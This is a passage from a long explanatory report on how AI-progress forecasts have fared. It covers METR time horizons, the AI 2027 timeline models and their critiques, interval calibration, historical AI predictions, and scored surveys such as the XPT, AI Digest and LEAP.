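Opus 4.6 then came out in February with an estimate of 12 hours. By March 5 Cotra considered her forecasts much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, which would require a doubling about every three and a half months.

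Another reason Cotra expected faster growth was that long projects are easier to divide. A team can split a month's work into pieces, but it can't usefully divide the steps of fixing one small bug. If year-long software projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably does two weeks of work might manage much longer projects too. Cotra doubted this would work completely, since dividing a large project well is itself difficult.

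Nobody has a measurement that could settle whether her January or March forecast was better. Both concerned the kind of tasks METR used in early 2026. METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is close to her January median and far below her March guess, but it comes from harder tasks.

### Stale starting points

A forecaster can choose a sensible growth rate and still be wrong because the starting figure is old. If a quantity doubles every four months, a starting figure that is four months out of date halves the forecast.

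Respondents to the AI Digest survey, for example, forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion. OpenAI's part of that figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI's retrospective estimate of the total at the end of 2024 is about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

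Most of the shortfall remains even after correcting the survey's old starting figure, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value in the survey, and applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. Epoch AI makes a more cautious correction. Many respondents described growth of two to three times a year, and three times $6.4 billion is $19.2 billion.

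A forecast that starts from an outdated baseline can still be too high. In one survey, some respondents forecast progress on SWE-bench Verified from a best score of 55%, because the organisers didn't add OpenAI's 71.7% until several weeks after the survey opened. The median forecast was still too high, at 88% against an actual 80.9%.

Published time horizons lag behind the best existing models because METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to test a model and skips some altogether, and because companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Changes in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it can also distort the trend's slope. OpenAI reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after its main training ended, while xAI took about one month with Grok 3. If delays have generally shrunk, release dates make progress look faster than it was, though models may improve during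 the wait, which would weaken the effect.

### When a trend should bend or steepen

Every exponential trend in technology ends, but past data seldom show when. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to time horizons because it sees no slowdown in them. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Arguments about when a trend will slow therefore have to rest on knowledge of what drives it.

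Money is one such driver. A training budget that triples every year grows 243-fold in five years, and at some point nobody can pay for the next increase. The AI Futures Project expects growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow. In February 2026 Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of that organisation extrapolated from the pace of progress they had observed and placed the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and labour, the period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

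Training data can also run short. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply outside mathematics and coding, to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm. Progress could stay fast in mathematics and coding while slowing on a broader measure. Naam sees signs of this inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

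The main argument for a steeper trend is that AI now helps to build better AI. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its main result is that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution probably explains most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent more.

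Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published graph could also reflect a single jump brought by a new family of models. Suppose a capability index used to rise 15 points a year. After six months, a one-time jump of 7 points followed by the old slope gives a gain of 14.5 points, while a doubled slope gives 15. After two years, the gains are 37 and 60. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with several trend lines and favours a mixture of a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models appeared and a slope about 1.6 times the old one. METR argues against a jump alone, but the mixture also fits the data well and gives a slower forecast.

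Even if AI has doubled the pace, the acceleration may not sustain itself, because research also needs experiments, which use scarce computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from extra AI labour rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, when AI can suggest far more experiments than a company can run. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but has only moderately changed his estimate of how likely runaway progress is to follow.

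### Biological anchors

Some researchers build models that combine several trends to forecast a date. In 2020 Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when someone would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She used biology to estimate how much computation this might require. Her lowest estimate was roughly the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and her highest was the computation performed by all the brains in evolutionary history. The estimates in between were based on neural networks of about the brain's capacity.

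She then projected the price of computation, the most anyone would spend on training, and *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the computation needed, which is falling, meets the amount developers can buy, which is growing. Her median date for this was about 2050.

Algorithmic progress was the parameter Cotra got most wrong. She assumed that every two to three years, better methods would halve the computation needed. The main study available to her, on image recognition, had found a halving every 16 months, but she chose a slower rate. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated a halving about every eight months for language models. Over ten years, a halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement 16-fold, while a halving every eight months cuts it about 33,000-fold. Her detailed comparison with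 brains could do little to offset the effect of such a large error on the forecast date.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, mainly because of further thought and discussion rather than new events. Some critics suspect that social pressure shapes such models, since a modeller can adjust the many uncertain parameters until the date sounds respectable. This is hard to prove or disprove. Cotra had very little research on algorithmic progress to draw on, which is enough to explain the error.

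Tom Davidson's later model of AI takeoff had a similar problem. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, correcting some of its key parameters moves the median date from around 2040 to around 2030.

### AI 2027's curve

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 and extends the trend until it reaches a threshold, which Lifland set at ten years of human work and his co-author set at six weeks.

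The model gave a large weight, 45% in Lifland's case, to faster-than-exponential growth. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

titotal, the blogger who criticised LEAP's question and who is a computational physicist, examined the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting time horizon. A Reddit user had changed the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still often predicted a superhuman coder within a few years.

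Assuming 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 15 minutes to ten years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on this curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but only 8 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those extra doublings would take over 13 years.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That deals with the nanosecond example. It also means that the forecast depends heavily on the current doubling time and the 10% reduction, and forecasters know neither well.

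The reply gives two main reasons to expect growth of this kind. First, an AI that could do everything human experts do, however long it took them, would have an infinite time horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. Second, very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another. titotal doubts this for current AI, which learns from examples, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

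The first reason is sound if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when growth must exceed the exponential trend. Lifland guessed that the effect would become substantial when tasks take weeks to months. By his estimates, the model's curve was too aggressive for shorter tasks.

titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. They fitted about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this part of the critique.

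The model's second version, which its authors preferred, began with the RE-Bench test of machine-learning tasks. They fitted an S-curve to its scores but had to guess the ceiling. They chose 2.0, which is above the tasks' average maximum of 1.82. titotal found that a fit without a guessed ceiling implied that scores had already almost stopped rising. In any case, the simulations used the forecasters' own estimates for this step rather than the fitted curve.

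Running the simpler model backwards exposed a mistake in the code, because the model implied that AI had slowed research in 2022. The code estimated AI's effect on research speed halfway to a superhuman coder as the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, about 3.1 times normal speed. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives about 1.9. Fixing this made the median date nine months later. All the corrections together, including those suggested by another critic, moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

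### A graph that did not come from the model

Many more people saw a graph on the *AI 2027* website than read the code. The graph showed past time horizons and a curve rising steeply into 2027. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, later posted new METR results beside the curve as evidence for it, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to be sure.

titotal discovered that the model had not produced the curve. Lifland had drawn it separately as a simplified illustration, with each doubling 15% faster than the last. He later found that it didn't show that either. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so in minutes the steps would run from 4 to 16 to 256, instead of from 4 to 8 to 16. The resulting curve rose too fast in 2025, though it ended up in a similar place at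 the start of 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised, but argued that the error had understated their case, because the new results would have looked even better against the model's actual trajectory, which was lower. They were right about the direction of the error, but readers who judged the model by how well the curve fitted were judging a curve that was not the model's actual trajectory. The difference affected the results when the AI Futures Project compared the scenario with events in 2025. Time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central model trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the website.

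The replacement, the AI Futures Model, came out at the end of 2025. It keeps the same type of curve, but its median assumption is that each doubling is 8% easier than the last, instead of 10%. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also raised their estimate of the current doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. Leaving out any speed-up from AI research, these two modest changes move the point where the curve reaches infinity from 45 months away to between 69 and 75.

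In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher published a simpler version of the new model. It has fewer parameters, so readers can more easily see which assumptions produce the date.

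## Overconfident dates and ranges that are too narrow

A forecast can be biased, overconfident or both. Suppose the best score on a test turns out to be 90%. Dev's median forecast was 70%, with a 90% interval from 40% to 95%. Eva's median was 85%, with a 90% interval from 84% to 86%. Dev's median was 20 points too low, so he needed a better estimate of the trend, but his interval included the result. Eva's median was only 5 points too low, but she gave just a 5% chance to scores above 86%, so she mainly needed a wider interval. On the interval score, where lower is better, Dev gets 55 and Eva gets 82.

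### Ranges that cannot all be right

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), machine learning security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. For half the questions, readers had to give the probability of an event. For the other half, they had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

Carlini (2025) published the spread of answers the following February. For one question, people gave a range for the share of other participants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Anyone with no idea could have answered "0% to 100%", but most people gave narrow ranges, which overlapped so little that at most half of them can be right, whatever the result.

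Counting how many of the readers' 90% ranges contain each possible score can reveal overconfidence before the result is known. If no score lies in more than half of the ranges, at least half the readers will miss, whereas well-calibrated 90% ranges should miss about one time in ten. Better ranges on other questions could offset the misses on one such question, but Carlini found overconfidence across the whole survey. A few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI laboratory would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while another gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion.

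Some readers also guessed too low. Their ranges for the programming contest ended below the middle of the field, a level that OpenAI's o1 model had probably passed before they answered. Carlini suspects that such readers had last tried AI in early 2023. Readers who thought the cost of training a model might reach tens of billions of dollars gave much wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay below one billion.

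Carlini thought he might start grading the clearest questions in 2026, but no public scoring seems to have followed by early December. His survey shows that many ranges conflict, but not yet which ones were wrong. The respondents were readers of one website, and the form capped one answer at $3 trillion, which cut some ranges short.

### Counting the misses

Once results are in, anyone can count how many fell inside a forecaster's intervals. For ten independent questions and honest 90% intervals, the chance of five or fewer hits is

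Σ C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10−k), for k from 0 to 5, ≈ 0.0016

or about 0.16%. The table compares this forecaster with one whose "90%" intervals really contain the result only half the time.

| Hits in ten questions | Chance if intervals are honest | Chance if they really cover 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 26% | 99% |
| 7 or fewer | 7% | 95% |
| 6 or fewer | 1.3% | 83% |
| 5 or fewer | 0.16% | 62% |

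If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 90% ranges for ten questions, seven hits could easily be bad luck, but five would be very hard to explain that way if the questions were independent. Questions about AI seldom are. If progress speeds up, forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and new theorems can all miss together. The forecaster still averages one miss per ten questions, so five or more misses can happen at most a fifth of the time, but that limit is far above the 0.16% chance for independent questions. For the same reason, a hundred people's forecasts on one question are closer to one test than to a hundred.

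It also helps to note whether each miss was above or below the range, because misses on both sides suggest that the ranges are too narrow, while misses on one side suggest bias. Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) compared the results of 69 resolved questions with the forecast percentiles. If forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of results should fall below the 10th percentile and half below the median. Prieto found no clear departure from this overall, but pooling the questions hid opposite errors, with benchmarks rising faster than forecast and computing hardware more slowly. When Metaculus was too optimistic, more than half of the results fell below the 10th percentile, compared with the one in five expected from calibrated forecasts.

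Experts do sometimes give ranges that hold up. Alexander found that AI researchers' 90% intervals for milestones they had dated in 2016 had missed only once. The miss was on the video game Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten people by then. A high hit rate is less impressive if the ranges are very wide.

### The most likely year is not the expected year

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level are usually lopsided. It can't arrive before today, but it could take many decades. A common way to describe this is a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. If the median wait is m and the spread of the logarithm is σ, then

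mode = m × e^(−σ²)  and  mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

The *mode* is the most likely moment of arrival, where the curve peaks, and the *mean* is the average wait. With a median of 6 years and σ = 1, the three summaries are far apart:

| Summary | Years from now | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.2 | 16% |
| Median | 6.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 9.9 | 69% |

The 90% interval runs from about 1 year to 31 years. The arrival has only about an 11% chance of falling in even the most likely twelve months, so a story set in that year will probably get the date wrong even if the forecast behind it is excellent.

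Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario in *AI 2027* one period at a time, each building on the last. If a story has ten steps and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole story has less than a 3% chance. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

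Several news outlets took 2027 as the date the authors expected. When new forecasts appeared at the end of 2025, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". TechCentral.ie wrote that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that such articles compared an old mode with a new median. In the lognormal example, that comparison would show an apparent delay of almost four years even if the forecast had not changed.

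The articles were right, though, that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The organisation accepts that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. The misreading was also easy to make because the scenario had a year in its title and "predictive accuracy" as its stated goal.

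### When a forecaster should expect to change their mind

Someone who knows today that they will be more optimistic next year should be more optimistic today. A probability should equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster might hold later, weighted by their chances. Suppose Eva gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035. She sees a one-in-three chance that next year's models will impress her, which would raise her forecast to 50%. Otherwise she will lower it to 20%:

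(1/3) × 50% + (2/3) × 20% = 30%

She will probably lower her estimate, but the possible rise is larger than the possible fall, so her expected change is zero. If the average of her possible later estimates were 40%, her estimate should already be 40%.

This rule applies to probabilities and means, but not to medians or modes. Forecast dates also tend to move later as time passes. In the lognormal example, there is a 76% chance that AI has not arrived after three years. With no other evidence, the median then moves from 6 years after the original forecast to 8.2, and the mean from 9.9 to 12.5. In the other 24% of cases, AI has arrived after 1.8 years on average, so the mean across all cases is still 9.9. A forecaster whose date moves two years later over three years may have made no mistake. Waiting alone pushes dates later, so it can't explain dates that keep moving earlier.

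The AI Futures Project has collected the median AGI dates of its two best-known forecasters. It now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row follows from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both dates about a year and a half earlier.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Late 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
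| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland's date moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be 1 in 16. That is some evidence of a bias, but not strong evidence, since many people publish forecasts and some will have such a run by luck. The likely cause is that Lifland deliberately discounted short timelines in 2021, because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them, and then undid much of that discount over the next four years.

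Past changes in a forecast are also a poor guide to its next revision. FutureSearch's own forecasters had been more conservative than the AI 2027 forecasters, who, it notes, moved towards its position during 2025 and then "snapped back" early in 2026. Anyone who expected the delays to continue in January 2026 would have been wrong by April.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly shorter timelines and felt "somewhat more confident" in them. METR's assessment of Anthropic followed less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that it implies AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even the most aggressive of their August models had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. This shows that even people known for short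 timelines can be too sure that progress won't be faster than they expect. It doesn't prove that the model's range was too narrow, because a 4% event should happen once in 25 times and METR's estimate is uncertain.

They now give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development. The post's full title, which says the "intelligence explosion" looks set for 2027 after all, will again reach more people than those numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists other people who revised their timelines that month. Most were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be.

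### Two crowds that moved earlier

Around June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question, which uses a four-part test, was June 23, 2028. Later that year it was September 3, 2027, almost ten months earlier. The median for the stronger "general AI" question moved from February 2033 to November 8, 2030.

The range beside the first median also narrowed, from November 2026 to March 2032 in the earlier forecast to September 2026 to November 2029 in the later one. Metaculus normally shows the middle half of the forecast there, so half of all results should fall outside such ranges even if the crowd is perfectly calibrated. A reader who mistakes the range for a 90% interval will think the forecasters are far more certain than they are.

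Two readings give only one revision, and much happened between them, so the change isn't evidence that the June forecast was careless. Over a longer period, the median has moved in both directions. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. That month passed, and by June the median was more than two years after that. A 25-year shift means the crowd was either badly wrong in 2020 or overreacted afterwards. The later readings are much closer to January 2026 than to the original date, which suggests the error was in 2020.

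The LEAP panel's ratings of AI's impact by 2040 changed less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 15% of the experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their forecast by more than a point, while 11% lowered it by that much. Nine months of news could easily explain the small rise in the average. But if the average rises every time the institute repeats the question, readers could fairly ask why the panel doesn't raise its forecast further in one step.

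In the same wave, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was 18 minutes below the median forecast, with seven months of the year remaining. Medians alone can't show whether the panellists' ranges allowed for such a jump.

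### Seventy years of dated predictions

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would fool about 30% of judges in a short conversation. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and people still cite his forecast as a reason to distrust anyone who puts a date on AI.

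In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for a pattern in 95 dated predictions made since the 1950s. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. A popular joke about the field is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, but they found no sign of this. Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'.

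That finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions and found that 54% of those by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The groups are small, but their predictions no longer look alike.

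A second finding, that failed predictions resemble the whole set, has a subtler flaw. Suppose three people in 1990 predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, only the two shorter predictions could have failed, whatever the reasoning behind them. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this selection for shorter predictions makes the comparison a poor guide to whether newer predictions share the old flaws.

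AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waiting times. People may be naming a comfortable number of years and ignoring the evidence, but a reasonable forecast can also behave this way. If AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is always about 13.5 years away.

Simon's optimism was not typical of his colleagues either. All six public predictions from before 1980 in the data put AI less than 30 years away, but the median answer in an early survey of 63 people by the AI researcher Donald Michie was 50 years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds more generally that people who make public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. A history built from famous quotations will therefore make the field look more overconfident about early dates than it was.

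Armstrong and Sotala's follow-up paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous predictions. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong summarises the cases as illustrating the "general overconfidence of experts" and the need for more uncertainty in every type of prediction, including predictions of slow progress.

### Confident that it will take decades, or never happen

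*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the tournament's AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' log score will be −4.6 and the experts' −2.4. If he doesn't, the scores will be −0.01 and −0.09. The superforecasters will therefore either beat the experts by less than a tenth of a point or trail them by more than two.

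One group's 90% interval for "advanced AI" ran from 2035 to 2120. Although it spans 85 years, the interval leaves only a 5% chance that advanced AI arrives before 2035, and people planning for AI most need the near end to be right. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give up to a 65% chance of a similar milestone before 2028. Differences in definition can hardly explain such a large gap, so at least one group is probably far too confident.

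Calling AI impossible gives it a probability of zero, usually with no deadline, so events can refute the claim but never confirm it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own *Gödel sentence*, a statement about itself that a consistent formal system cannot prove. Armstrong and Sotala reply that Lucas assumed a real program would behave like an ideal logical system rather than like a person, and that nobody has shown that people can recognise their own Gödel sentences. They suggest keeping a weaker, testable claim, such as that designers of advanced AI will have to deal with problems of self-reference.

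Sceptics also make predictions with deadlines. *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that at the end of that year AI will not be meaningfully improving itself and will not have fully automated AI research. The prediction about full automation may well come true. The one about self-improvement already looks doubtful a year before the deadline, because METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. How doubtful it looks depends on what "meaningfully" means. The post also states the prediction without a probability, so readers can't tell whether its author was 60% or 99% confident.

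## What scored forecasts show about the direction of error

Since 2022, results have mostly exceeded forecasts for benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, which is the opposite of what someone who thinks AI is overhyped would expect. Forecasts about computing hardware, laboratory skills and public opinion have tended to be too high.

### A balanced record before ChatGPT

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered prize money. Its 111 questions were due to resolve between six months and more than six years later. Prieto analysed the 69 that had a clear answer by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of new papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

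The forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for hardware and paper counts, so they had no overall bias in either direction. They were also slightly too high for the economic indicators, but chance could explain that.

One reading is that AI gets better at tests faster than people expect, while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto saw problems with this reading. Some hardware questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also resolved before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

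The crowd wasn't very accurate either. On the scale Prieto used, a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the allowed range, scores zero. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament and 2.17 on all of Metaculus's numerical questions. On about 30% of the tournament's questions, it did no better than the flat forecast. An analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021 had found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much progress.

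### Four surprises in the XPT

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 169 participants in the XPT met between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had results, and four of those 38 concerned AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

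| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all four would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models drove all four, so anyone who underestimated language models would probably miss on every question. The chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The forecasts still look poor at these upper limits, but much less so than under the assumption of independence.

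Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The superforecasters' climate forecasts helped offset their larger errors on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the climate experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields but were closer to the truth only on AI, so the XPT results don't support a general rule that people underestimate technology.

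Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules predict both well. The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. But "no change" would have been a very bad forecast for the four AI outcomes, so its good average over 38 mixed questions is no reason to use it for AI.

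### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest survey's 421 respondents were much more bullish than the XPT's participants. AI Digest recruited them mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

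| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
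| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Its chemical, biological and nuclear rating rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Its persuasion rating rises to high | Medium | 40% chance | Not scored |
| Its model autonomy rating rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
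| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The three risk ratings that the organisers could score all rose, and the median probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The biological forecast worsened the average most. Many respondents doubted that a model could devise a novel threat, but OpenAI would also rate a model "high" if it gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how soon that would happen.

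The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, even though the respondents' reasoning was sensible. They argued that laboratories were working hard on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI agrees with both points and can't fully explain the result. Flawed problems don't seem to be the reason, because the models Epoch tested had together solved 87% of the problems, though no single model solved that many. The AI Futures Project made a similar error in its *AI 2027* scenario, predicting a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%.

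The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast combines two opposite errors. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25% while the survey was open. The median of the answers given before that was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. A small crowd of 15 people overestimated by much more in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). In early 2025 their median was 65.7%, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 52% to 78%, but models reached only 40.7%. Part of the overreaction came from relying on OpenAI's own test of o3, which never scored above 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests.

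The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, but respondents overestimated the rise in public concern. The median respondent expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, and it rose by about 0.2. Epoch AI suspects that many people simply chose a small round number. Some of those who answered more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to capture the public's attention.

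About a third of the respondents also gave 80% ranges. Across the seven numerical questions, roughly three-quarters of these ranges contained the result, so the respondents as a group were only slightly overconfident. They again did worst on revenue, where 58% of the ranges contained the result. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% did, although the median forecast was too high.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026 and 2030

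LEAP's panel, which includes professors of computer science and economics, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, is closer to mainstream expert opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath to reach 75% by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. The best score reached 94% by September 2026, though even 75% may not have been achievable before Epoch AI repaired the test.

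A forecast about programming became outdated even sooner. In November and December 2025, the institute asked the panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the results came out.

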